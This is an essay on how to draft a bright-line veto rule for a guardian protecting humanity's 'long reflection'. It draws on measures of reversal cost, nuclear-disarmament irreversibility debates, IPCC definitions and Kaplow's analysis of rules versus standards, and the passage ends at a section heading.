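# Turning graded costs of reversal into a bright-line veto rule

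## What the veto is for and why it needs a threshold

The reflection period, often called the long reflection, is a proposed stretch of centuries or far longer in which humanity avoids irreversible commitments while it works out what is worth pursuing. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are its best-known proponents, and Ord gave it a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Such a period needs protection because one group could act early and settle matters for everyone else. One form of protection is a guardian, a human or artificial authority that may block irreversible actions and nothing else. The trigger is the condition that must hold before the guardian may use its veto. It is hard to write because actions are more or less reversible, depending on the cost, time and odds of undoing them, whereas the guardian either blocks an action or lets it pass. Someone therefore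 has to decide how irreversible an action must be before the guardian may block it.

### The reflection period

In 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord divides humanity's long-run strategy into three phases. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is very low and stays low. The second is a period of reflection that lasts "as long as it needs to be". Humanity starts building the future it has chosen only in the third. It is prudent to spend a good while deciding what to do with the universe, because people may be unable to revise what they do.

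In an early interview collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill starts with the example of Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who defended slavery. He reasons that people today probably make moral mistakes as deep as that one, so they should keep their options open and improve their moral understanding before they carry those mistakes to other stars. He imagines ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. That is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, and humanity might last for several billion. He compares the debate to the few minutes' thought that anyone should give to choosing a career.

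The long reflection has no agreed length. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists figures from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years in another of MacAskill's interviews. The length matters for drafting a veto because it determines which losses could be reversed before the reflection ends. A forest that needs five hundred years to regrow, for example, would be back long before the end of a ten-thousand-year reflection but still missing at the end of a two-hundred-year one. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the reflection, which he compares to the Renaissance. A veto trigger that suits his version must therefore allow most of what people do.

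MacAskill has since put less emphasis on reflection being very long. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, he proposes short periods of reflection that people can renew. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. For example, a country that leads in AI could pause its most advanced development for a month. Decision-makers would know more by the end of the month and could then add another, and later perhaps several at once. In another example, a global convention has one month to write a constitution and may adopt a temporary one that lasts a year, until the parties renegotiate. MacAskill thinks a month is feasible, unlike centuries, and he expects that people who have reflected a little will see why they should reflect more. In Forethought's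 *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one proposal among others for what a viatopia could be, though he still lists keeping a wide variety of futures possible among the things a good one might need.

With renewal, a harmless project vetoed by mistake waits a month instead of a century. The veto still needs a trigger, because a probe that leaves the solar system during a one-month pause is as impossible to recall as one that leaves during a pause of centuries. MacAskill describes one way renewal can go wrong, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that can entrench itself for ten years may use them to secure twenty more, and then forty. He presents renewable reflection as the benign version of the same dynamic, but a commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the forum copy of the essay, replied that conventions of ever greater length also look like a gradual slide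 into lock-in. Another commenter worried that people who want fast progress may see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one.

### A guardian with a single power

MacAskill has said that the mechanics of the reflection period still need much work, and enforcement is the hardest part. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, explains why good will would not be enough. If a group believes that the first to explore the galaxy will gain more than it would from waiting, it has a selfish reason to break the reflection. Everyone else can work this out and will expect a break, which makes waiting look even worse. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the reflection, and that founding them would be the kind of momentous decision the reflection was supposed to examine beforehand.

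A guardian with one narrow power is an attempt to get the protection without the authoritarian institutions. An authority with general powers would have to act on some view of what is good, and the premise of the reflection period is that nobody has a view worth acting on at that scale. MacAskill rejects a similar arrangement in an interview from MichaelA's collection, where he calls telling very capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do". A guardian that can only block projects doesn't need a theory of the good, only a view about what people can undo, which is a more modest thing to get right. Its mistakes are also generally milder, because people can lift a mistaken veto and carry out the project later, but they cannot take back a mistaken permission once an irreversible action is done.

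Blocking a project is easier to reverse than allowing an irreversible one, but waiting still causes some permanent losses. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, and people who would have gained from a blocked project die before anyone lifts the veto. The guardian is also a lasting constraint itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord grants that humanity may best reduce lock-in overall by locking in a few constraints. He leans towards soft ones, modelled on constitutions that set a very high bar for change but still allow it.

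A veto also needs an event to act on. Ord told 80,000 Hours that humanity might follow a bad path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so. He does not class this as an existential catastrophe because it has no irreversible moment, and for the same reason the guardian would have nothing to block. The guardian's mandate covers irreversible commitments, while slow failure falls to other institutions.

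The limited guardian therefore looks safer than a general one only if the limit holds. If the guardian can interpret "irreversible" however it likes, it can veto any action.

### How loosely writers have worded the trigger

The proponents' wording is too imprecise for a charter, which they were not trying to write. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity to be sufficiently confident of its direction before each action that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute refers to "an irreversible decision of immense importance". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes lock-in as the point at which arrangements become "effectively permanent". Discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 and 2023 was broader, covering "hard to reverse" changes that people could undo in theory but only at significant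 cost.

These phrases cover different actions. "Plausibly" sets a probability threshold without specifying it. "Substantial" and "immense" concern the size of the stakes, which is separate from permanence. A lost wedding ring, for example, may be gone for good without being a matter for a world authority. "Effectively" leaves open the possibility of some reversal. "Significant cost" brings in effort and money, without specifying how much or who bears them. Draining a large wetland would probably fall under the forum's wording but not the Institute's, and under Ord's it would depend on whether one wetland is a substantial aspect of humanity's trajectory.

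The loosest wording of the veto would give a guardian a mandate over "practically irreversible" change. On the economist Robin Hanson's reading, such a guardian could have blocked the motor car. Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) excerpts his criticism. Hanson observes that small local choices tend to move together across people and time. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad that society could reverse them only at enormous cost, even where reversal is possible in principle. He considers such change quite common, and argues that preventing it for centuries would take a world government that might never end.

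Ord's Renaissance and Hanson's frozen world depict the same proposal with different thresholds for the veto. Ord assumes the veto will apply to a few enormous decisions, while Hanson assumes it will apply to the accumulated drift of ordinary life. Part of their disagreement is therefore about a threshold that neither has specified.

### Degrees of reversal and a yes-or-no veto

Every action is literally irreversible because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out, time runs only one way. Ord's account of humanity's potential has the same implication. In another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, he describes that potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about, and he told 80,000 Hours that it only ever gets smaller. Every choice removes some futures, if only trivial ones. A catastrophe differs from a trivial loss by degree,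 in how much is lost, how nearly people could recover it, what resources that would take, how soon they could do it and how likely they would be to succeed.

A veto is a yes-or-no decision, since a guardian cannot partly block a launch. The guardian might impose conditions or a delay instead, but it must first decide whether the action falls within its power, which is also a yes-or-no decision.

So the veto has to apply above some threshold of irreversibility. Wherever that threshold is, two nearly identical actions will fall on opposite sides of it, which will look arbitrary to whoever is on the wrong side. Leaving the threshold out of the charter does not avoid this, because the guardian then picks one each time it rules, and the people whose project is at stake learn what it was afterwards.

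A charter can state the threshold for a veto as a bright-line rule or as a standard. A bright-line rule fixes the trigger in advance, so applying it takes some fact-finding but little judgment. "No lorry over ten tonnes may cross the bridge" is a bright-line rule. A standard describes the trigger in general terms, such as "practically irreversible", and someone has to decide what those terms mean in each case. A sign banning lorries that are "too heavy" would set a standard.

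The general words in a standard are usually vague, meaning that they set no sharp boundary between the things they apply to and the things they don't. In a borderline case, a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Vagueness is different from ignorance. An engineer may know a lorry's weight to the gram and still be unable to say whether it is "too heavy". Similarly, a guardian could have a complete and accurate forecast of what it would take to undo an action and still not know whether the action is practically irreversible.

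### Five proposals before the guardian

Five invented proposals give the guardian something to rule on. None describes a real plan.

- Proposal A: a consortium wants to send self-replicating probes, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever matter they find, towards other galaxies. Because nothing outruns light and the universe is expanding, a fast enough probe eventually passes beyond any pursuer and any order from Earth. Even one small probe that arrives could turn a whole star system to its builders' purposes and fortify it.
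- Proposal B: an observatory wants to beam a powerful radio message at nearby stars, with a description of humanity and its location. No later signal can overtake the message. Whether anyone will receive it is unknown, so the sending is irreversible while its consequences may be nil.
- Proposal C: a convention of states wants to adopt a world constitution that only a nearly unanimous vote can amend. Repeal is a matter of ink and signatures, and the text provides a procedure for it. In practice a handful of states that like the arrangement could keep it in force indefinitely.
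- Proposal D: a government wants to drain a vast wetland and farm it. A later government could stop the pumps and let the water return. The old soils and some of the species might take very long to come back, or might not come back at all.
- Proposal E: a health programme wants to introduce a heritable gene edit, a change to human DNA that children inherit from their parents, and to spread it through the population. A second edit could in principle restore the old sequence, but by then most people would carry the new one and many might refuse to part with it.

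Intuition quickly sorts some of these cases but not others. Stocker counts space colonisation, contact with alien civilisations and changes to the human genome among irreversible decisions, which covers A, B and E. He also doubts that people could reverse certain political reforms, which may cover C, but thinks environmental damage may be fixable. Ord, however, told the Future of Life Institute that people already feel the force of irrevocable loss when someone damages an ecosystem for a passing benefit. The two therefore differ on whether damage to the wetland counts as reversible, though neither has the facts about wetlands wrong.

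To settle a case like that, whoever drafts the trigger first has to measure how hard actions are to reverse, because a threshold needs a scale. The drafter then chooses between a rule and a standard, and places the line somewhere between actions that are easy to undo and those that are hopeless to undo. The guardian will have reason to read the trigger broadly, and people with projects will have reason to keep them just below the line. The drafter has to check for both problems before deciding how much judgment to allow around the fixed line, and before testing a finished clause on proposals A to E.

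## Measuring how hard an action is to undo

Reversal cost alone is a poor guide for the veto, though it is the obvious scale. It means the resources people would need to restore the earlier state, or one close enough to it. Some actions would be cheap to undo, but only if enough people agreed to it. Others would take generations to undo regardless of spending, and a few could not be undone at any price.

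### What people mean by "irreversible"

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, doubts that a clear line separates reversible effects from irreversible ones. He suggests that effects lie on a continuum and that what matters is the cost of reversing them. People can often return developed land to its original state at considerable expense, and can even restore lost forests. In other cases the expense is prohibitive or nothing would work, as with people who have died from air pollution.

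How hard an act is to undo also depends on how someone describes it. A government that builds a highway in upstate New York in May can remove the road some day, but it cannot put the land to another use in that same May. If the description includes everything about an act, down to its date, the act is irreversible by definition. A guardian that could choose its own descriptions could therefore veto any act. To prevent this, the charter has to specify which state of the world people must be able to restore. For the highway, a sensible candidate is open land where the road now runs, regardless of the date.

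People who call a loss irreversible often mean little more than that it is serious. Permanence is part of why two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses, but a permanent loss can also be trivial, like losing a wisdom tooth. Sunstein thinks environmentalists use the word for changes that are large, harmful and permanent or nearly so, much as a court requires harm to be both serious and irreparable before it grants a preliminary injunction.

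Economists call a decision irreversible when it involves sunk costs, which nobody can recover. A firm can't get back what it spent on advertising, for example, whereas someone who buys a bond can resell it. Anyone who sinks a cost also gives up the chance to wait for better information, and economists call the value of that chance option value. Sunstein takes an example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth but expect to learn more, they should pay something to postpone the felling. The argument for a reflection period is similar, except that the knowledge gained by waiting is moral. However, many decisions involve sunk costs whichever option is chosen. A country that cuts its emissions, for example, has to invest in new equipment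 and can't recover that capital.

Seriousness and sunk cost don't quite capture the loss of a species. Sunstein argues that people who object to the extinction of the tiger mean that something unique has been lost, and that money is not the same kind of thing. They can object on these grounds without thinking that tigers are infinitely valuable.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, divides the word differently, into thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, a process such as stirring milk into tea is irreversible if it increases total entropy (roughly, disorder), so that nothing can put the system and its surroundings back exactly as they were. In medicine, irreversible damage is damage that neither the body nor any treatment can repair. The medical term usually also implies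 that the change is bad, since doctors rarely call a recovery irreversible. The economic sense again refers to sunk costs.

The thermodynamic sense of irreversibility would let a guardian veto practically everything, and the economic sense would let it veto the purchase of office computers, which sell second-hand for much less than they cost. The medical sense is the closest fit for a veto, because it depends on whether any available treatment can return a damaged condition to an earlier one. Seriousness matters too, but a charter can state it as a separate condition. If a single measure combined seriousness with irreversibility, the guardian could treat a very bad but repairable harm as irreversible.

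### Choices that come before any figure

Nobody can estimate the cost of reversing an action without specifying the state to return to. For proposal B, the radio message to nearby stars, that state could be life on Earth as it was the day before, which returns as soon as the transmitter is switched off. It could also be a galaxy in which no signal carries humanity's location, which nobody can ever restore. Drafters also have to choose between the state just before the action and the state that would have existed without it. If the wetland in proposal D was already drying out when the pumps started, a government that restores it to its condition that day is bringing back wetland that would have dried out anyway.

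The next choice is how closely the restored state must match the original. The chance of restoring the wetland may be high if a working wetland with most of its former wildlife is enough, but close to zero if the same species must return in the same numbers. Following Sunstein's point about unique things, a charter that treats a particular species as irreplaceable should make its survival part of the state that people must be able to restore, because a larger repair budget would not bring it back.

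How hard an action is to undo also depends on who pays to undo it. The whole world could easily afford to restore a wetland that the country that owns it might be far too poor to restore alone. The charter could measure cost against the resources of whoever acted, whoever suffers from the action, or the world. World output is the most convenient unit for comparing proposals that affect things as different as a wetland and a constitution, but it is lenient because it assumes that the rest of the world would help.

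How hard an action seems to undo can depend heavily on which technologies the drafter counts. If the drafter counts only methods that exist today, proposal E, the heritable gene edit, may look impossible to reverse across a whole population. If the drafter counts anything that future science might achieve, people can call almost any loss temporary, including an extinction. A middle course is to weight an untried method by the probability that it will work in time. The drafter then has to state any optimism about future inventions as a probability, which others can dispute.

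The last choice is the time period to consider, including when it starts and how long it lasts. The consortium behind proposal A could probably still order its probes to shut down in the first hour after launch, but some years later no order would stop them. A charter that measures the difficulty of reversal at launch, when reversal is easiest, would make the probes look far safer than they are. It is more cautious to measure the difficulty once the action has taken full effect, since people often discover a mistake only then.

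### The precedent of nuclear disarmament

Diplomats have also struggled for a quarter of a century to define irreversibility. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits them to pursue nuclear disarmament, agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to disarmament, but they did not agree on what it meant. They want disarmament to be hard to undo, whereas the guardian blocks actions that are too hard to undo, but both need a way to measure the difficulty.

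The Swiss government commissioned *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) from VERTIC, a London research centre that works on checking compliance with treaties. The study rejects the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the irreversible, what no one can undo, as useless for disarmament, because a state with the will, resources and knowledge can always rearm. Following Sunstein, it instead grades disarmament by how costly and difficult rearming would be. At the low end of this scale is a state that has taken its warheads apart but kept the factories and the bomb material. At the high end is a state that has also given up the material, the plants that make it and the means of delivery. That state would need a great deal of time and money to rearm, and other countries would probably notice.

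Where a step falls on the scale depends on technical details. A state that dilutes highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel would have to enrich it again before making a bomb. Plutonium mixed with uranium is much easier to recover, because chemical treatment separates the two. The disablement of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site was meant to delay any restart by about a year, which Cliff and colleagues call "hardly an irreversible setback".

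Two ideas from the study apply to the guardian's problem. The US National Academy of Sciences proposed making surplus weapons plutonium about as hard to use as the plutonium in spent civilian fuel. Going further would add little security while the larger civilian stock remained, since anyone who wanted plutonium could turn to that stock instead. Likewise, an action's reversal cost is the difficulty of the easiest way to undo it, so it is a mistake to assess only the most obvious way. The Academy also considered burying plutonium in deep boreholes, where thieves could hardly get at it but the state that controlled the site still could, so difficulty also depends on who is trying. Under proposal C, the world constitution, the few states that like the arrangement could end it whenever they chose, while everyone else might never be able to. An estimate for C therefore has to measure how hard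 reversal would be for the people who would want it.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends VERTIC's scale both politically and technologically. He adds further stages after the loss of weapons plants: limits on civil nuclear power, then limits on major conventional weapons, and finally a decline in the culture that values military strength. He distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intent to do so. He argues that a weapons complex lasts only as long as people fund it, staff it and believe in it, so disarmament becomes harder to reverse as materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs deteriorate. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed, and he tests it only against the partial decline of the US complex after the Cold War. He treats total irreversibility as an ideal that can guide policy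 but can't be reached.

The guardian's estimates should include both capacity and intent. Much of the doubt about proposals C and E is about intent, so a measure based only on engineering could make both seem easy to undo.

A drafter also cannot tell from a legal text how likely it is to be repealed. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) compares six arms-control agreements and initiatives and concludes that the more flexible ones tended to last longer. The paper presents this as a surprising result from a first, deliberately varied set of cases, so it is suggestive at most. Still, nearly all arms-control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and some have lasted for decades. An easy exit in proposal C would not guarantee that states would ever leave, and might even make them more content to stay.

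Another test for disarmament is whether anyone would notice a reversal. *The Irreversibility Paradox* reports that an international partnership on disarmament verification considers irreversibility adequate when a country "cannot reverse its commitment without the observing country being made aware". This test gives a yes-or-no answer, which the spectrum does not, but it measures whether a reversal would be detected, not how hard it would be. Cliff and colleagues point out that inspectors can detect rearmament and may deter it, but cannot by themselves prevent it. VCDNP's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from a research centre in Vienna, separately estimates how hard each of nine steps towards disarmament would be to reverse and how hard it would be to verify. The detection test is the wrong one for a guardian, because nobody could bring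 back the probes of proposal A even if everyone on Earth watched them leave.

In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Christopher Ford (2024), a former US arms-control official, objects to the word "irreversibility" and calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". People who built nuclear weapons from scratch once can do it again, and more easily, because they now know that it works. Ford thinks it is worthwhile to ask how difficult, slow and expensive rearmament would be, but the answers are matters of degree. He also denies that making reversal harder is always better. After the Cold War the United States kept a reserve of retired warheads in case it needed them again, and Ford believes it would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly without that reserve.

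His claim that irreversibility is a fiction holds wherever knowledge survives and people can rebuild, but not for proposal A, where the speed of light prevents reversal. For most other actions, a charter therefore can't use the word "irreversible" without qualification, because the guardian could block almost nothing on Ford's strict reading and everything on Sunstein's narrow descriptions.

Governments have since accepted the idea of a spectrum without turning it into a rule. In 2023 Norway raised irreversibility on behalf of four states at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, part of a series held every five years to assess the treaty. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* (2024), the report of a meeting that the British and Norwegian foreign ministries supported, set the goal of producing a working paper for that conference. Participants wanted rearmament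 to take too much time and money to be politically viable. They disagreed about whether they needed a definition of irreversibility, and some feared that a narrow one would be limiting.

By the time of the conference, the group had grown to 39 states. In Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, they describe irreversibility as a spectrum of legal, economic, social, political and technical measures, and concede that "nothing is ever truly irreversible". They asked for time to discuss the principle in the next review cycle. Several states also submitted a working paper on irreversibility to the conference, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists under 21 May. According to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the conference's president put forward four versions of a final document, and members did not agree on any. AP's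 *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row and came amid a dispute between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. Nothing in that account suggests that irreversibility caused the breakdown, but the principle still has no agreed definition.

Disarmament therefore provides a scale but no threshold. That is enough for diplomats, who only want states to move as far along the scale as possible, but the guardian has to approve or veto each proposal. The disarmament scale also combines cost, time and difficulty into one order. This works tolerably well for weapons, because a state that demolishes its enrichment plants makes rearmament more expensive, slower and less likely to succeed. For proposals C, D and E, however, cost, time and difficulty give different orders.

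### Recovery time and reachable states

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility by time alone. According to the glossary of its Sixth Assessment Report, a disturbed state is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes would take substantially longer than that timescale. This definition is valuable because it specifies a timescale. An ice sheet that would need several thousand years to regrow is irreversibly lost on a scale of centuries, but not on a scale of a hundred thousand years.

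A guardian could not adopt the definition unchanged, because it counts only natural recovery and ignores cost and deliberate repair. No natural process repeals a constitution or restores an edited gene across a population, so proposals C and E would count as irreversible even if people could undo them in a week. VERTIC's scale emphasizes human action instead, since rearmament depends entirely on what people do. The drafter needs both for the wetland, because engineers can stop the pumps but the soils will recover at their natural rate.

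Many environmental scientists are less careful about time than the IPCC. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 that made substantial use of the terms. About three-quarters of those gave no definition. Some authors called a change "irreversible" if it would outlast a period people care about, while others used the word for changes that nobody can ever reverse, such as extinction. The period also varied widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

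Researchers in AI safety have tried to express reversibility as a formula, so that a machine can pursue a goal without doing lasting damage. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) compares the situation a system has produced with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The measure uses how quickly the system could reach each possible state from either situation, and penalises the system for states that have become harder to reach. Breaking a vase thus brings a larger penalty than moving one, because the system can move the vase back. Turner and colleagues later proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation, which tracks the system's ability to achieve a range of goals instead of its access to particular states. The published tests of both measures used small grid worlds and simple simulated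 games. Both remain research tools, and a drafter cannot run the calculation for a wetland or a world government without a list of all its possible states. A drafter can still use the idea of an explicit baseline, which is equivalent to choosing the earlier state.

### Three measures and three different answers

The five proposals show what happens when cost, time and the chance of success don't vary together. All the figures below are invented. Cost is the central estimate for a full restoration, as a share of one year's world output. The years are the median time a successful restoration would take. The last column gives the chance that restoration would succeed with no limit on time or money. For D, restoration means a working wetland with most of its former species. If every species had to return, the 0.9 chance would be much lower.

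| Proposal | Cost | Median years | Chance of success at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: probes | no meaningful estimate | no meaningful estimate | below 0.01 |
| B: radio message | no meaningful estimate | no meaningful estimate | below 0.01 |
| C: world constitution | 0.1% | 40 | 0.3 |
| D: drained wetland | 2% | 30 | 0.9 |
| E: heritable gene edit | 0.5% | 80 | 0.6 |

A and B are nearly impossible to undo by any measure. Which of the other three is hardest depends on whether the drafter measures cost, time or the chance of success. D is the most expensive to undo, because it requires earthworks and compensation for farmers. E would be the slowest, because a change to inherited DNA takes generations to reverse. C is the least likely to be undone, because repeal never happens in seven cases out of ten.

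Combining the figures into a single score requires an exchange rate between money, years and odds. A simple index multiplies cost by years and divides by the chance of success, so a higher score means a harder reversal. D scores 2 × 30 ÷ 0.9, which is about 67, and E scores 0.5 × 80 ÷ 0.6, which is also about 67. C scores only 13 because its cost is tiny, although it is the most likely of the three to be permanent. Other formulas would rank them differently, and few people reading a charter would notice that the drafter had chosen an exchange rate.

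### Restoration probability under caps

A better approach is to set limits on time and cost openly and then ask a single question about probability. The limits are the caps. Restoration probability is the chance that people could restore the earlier state, or one close enough to it, within the time cap and at or below the cost cap. In symbols, with a time cap of *t* years and a cost cap of *k*:

R(*t*, *k*) = P(restoration succeeds, takes at most *t* years and costs at most *k*)

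A low R means that the action is hard to undo. Loosening a cap never lowers R, but R can't exceed the chance of success with no caps. R therefore stays below 0.01 for A and B whatever the caps. For the other three, it varies a lot with the caps, as these invented figures show.

| Proposal | 50 years and 1% of a year's output | 100 years and 3% of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| C: world constitution | 0.20 | 0.28 |
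| D: drained wetland | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| E: heritable gene edit | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With the tighter caps, D and E are both harder to undo than C. With the looser caps, C is the hardest to undo and D is by far the easiest.

The earlier estimates explain why the probability changes with the cap. Half of the successful restorations of the wetland take 30 years or less, so without a cap on cost the chance of restoring it within 50 years would be at least half of 0.9, or 0.45. But the typical cost is 2% of a year's output, so a cap of 1% rules out most of the ways the restoration could succeed, and the probability drops to 0.15. A cap of 3% allows nearly all of them.

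Time is the obstacle to reversing the gene edit. The median restoration takes 80 years, so even with unlimited money, at most half of the 0.6 probability of restoration can fall within 50 years. Allowing a century raises the figure to 0.40, and the remaining successes take even longer. Neither cap has much effect on the figure for the constitution, because repeal is cheap and most of the repeals that will ever happen come within the first 50 years. That figure is already 0.28, close to its ceiling of 0.3.

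So the choice of caps can reverse a ranking even when everyone accepts the same forecasts. The same pair of caps has to apply to every proposal, and the drafter should choose it before seeing the estimates. Otherwise an opponent of wetland farming could insist on 1%, and an opponent of world government on 3%. People can manipulate the estimates too, but the caps are at least few and visible.

There is a reasonable case for the looser pair of caps, which the worked example uses from here on. A 50-year cap treats any recovery that takes longer as no recovery, although a reflection period may last for centuries, and a 1% cap does the same to any recovery that costs more. Spread evenly over 30 years, the wetland's 2% bill comes to less than 0.07% of one year's world output annually, which is a lot of money but an amount the world could probably afford if it wanted the wetland back. However, loose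 caps leave other people to cover the expense. When the guardian lets the government drain the wetland because R is 0.85, it relies on people who may not yet be born to pay the 2%.

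## Choosing between a fixed rule and a standard

Once the drafter has fixed the caps, a bright-line rule could let the guardian block any action whose restoration probability is below a stated figure. A standard would instead let the guardian block any action that is "practically irreversible". Lawmakers face the same choice when they write speed limits and safety codes, and the best-known economic analysis of that choice is by Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School.

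### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two only by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), which restates the analysis, uses the example of chemicals released into a water supply. A rule lists the banned substances, while a standard bans "hazardous" releases and leaves a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

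The list takes more work to write, because someone has to study each substance in advance and decide what level is safe. A standard postpones that work. But the list is easier to use, since a factory manager or a judge only has to look up the substance, while under a standard both may need experts. People also tend to follow a rule more closely because they can find out what it requires. Fewer of them give up harmless activities for fear of a penalty, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones because they think a penalty is unlikely.

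A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is cheaper overall when cases are frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 20 to write and 10 per case. After *n* cases the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 10*n*, so the rule is cheaper from the ninth case.

This sum leaves out the rule's mistakes, which are over-inclusion (blocking actions it was meant to allow) and under-inclusion (allowing actions it was meant to block). If these mistakes add an average of 5 units per case, the rule's total becomes 100 + 6*n*, and the rule and the standard break even at 20 cases.

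| Cases | Standard | Rule | Rule with cruder sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 105 | 130 |
| 8 | 100 | 108 | 148 |
| 9 | 110 | 109 | 154 |
| 20 | 220 | 120 | 220 |
| 50 | 520 | 150 | 400 |

Cases are hard to count because, as Kaplow points out, a rule can guide many people who never go to court. An activity may therefore be common even if few disputes are reported. The guardian might hear five proposals in a century while the people running 200 other projects check whether they need its permission. If each check costs 0.1 units under a rule and 1 under a standard, the checks add 20 to the rule's 130 and 200 to the standard's 70. The rule then has the lower total cost, 150 against 270, even though the guardian has heard only five cases.

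For Kaplow, a law counts as a rule to the extent that people know its content in advance, whatever its wording. If everyone expects courts to follow a certain government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. A trigger with a number in it, however, may not work like a rule. A restoration probability is a forecast, and two competent panels might estimate it at 0.3 and 0.5 for the gene edit in proposal E. People can't know in advance what the trigger covers unless they can predict which estimate the guardian will adopt. To get the benefits of a rule, the charter also has to specify who makes the estimate, what evidence they use and how they combine forecasts that disagree, which makes it more work to write.

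A standard can also turn into a rule over time, because a court whose ruling governs later cases has in effect written part of a rule. Kaplow asks why lawmakers should wait for courts to do this. Waiting is useful if better information arrives in the meantime, but one case is only one data point, and lawmakers would often learn more from a commissioned study. They can also revise a rule when they learn something new. The guardian has less reason to wait than a court does, because if it wrongly permits an irreversible action, it can't use what it learns to reverse that action. With only five hearings in a century, it would also accumulate precedents very slowly.

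### Detail is a separate choice

Kaplow argues that how many distinctions a law makes is a separate question from whether someone makes them before or after the event, so rules are not necessarily simpler than standards. Tax codes are rules, but they are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked what someone ought to pay. A standard would be more precise than any rule only if adjudicators had unlimited time and money to consider every relevant fact, which they don't have in an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes.

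A veto trigger could therefore take any of four forms.

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Block any action whose restoration probability is below one figure | Set separate figures for ecosystems, constitutions, genomes and spacecraft |
| Standard | Block whatever is practically irreversible | Block whatever is practically irreversible after weighing a dozen listed factors |

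Detailed rules are more useful when the harm varies a lot from case to case and people can easily find out which category they are in. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads lorries may use to carry dangerous goods. Most drivers never learn these rules and don't need to, but the few who regularly carry such goods have good reason to study them. High spending on compliance may therefore reflect study by the people a law affects, so it doesn't show that the law is too complicated. Likewise, a government that wants to drain a wetland could ignore a long schedule for spacecraft.

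Kaplow adds that detail is more valuable in decisions that govern future conduct, such as licences and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). A detailed ruling on a licence directly determines what happens next, whereas one on damages changes behaviour only if people predicted it. A veto works like the refusal of a licence, so the guardian has reason to examine each proposal closely, though it could do so under either a rule or a standard.

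### Rules as limits on power

There are reasons besides cost to prefer a rule. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), treats rules partly as a way of dividing power. A restaurant that bans dogs presumably wants to spare its customers annoyance. The ban serves this purpose imperfectly, because it keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy customers. A doorman with good judgment would serve the purpose better by letting in every dog he thought was quiet, but he would no longer be following the rule. The rule denies him the power to decide which dogs would annoy customers. It prevents some good decisions as well as bad ones, and Schauer thinks this can be worthwhile when the people who decide are likely to decide badly.

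A fixed rule would limit the guardian's discretion over cases like the wetland in proposal D. With the looser caps, the wetland's restoration probability is 0.85. If the charter sets the veto threshold anywhere below that figure, a guardian that cares deeply about wetlands cannot veto the drainage, even for excellent reasons. Under the wording "practically irreversible", it could veto the drainage by arguing that restored soil is never quite the same.

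A rule alone cannot restrain a guardian that nobody can overrule, but it makes a breach easier to spot. Korobkin (2000) similarly argues in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that judges with a personal agenda can misapply either a rule or a standard, but mistakes in applying a rule tend to be more obvious, so a higher court can correct them more easily.

### Korobkin's behavioural revision

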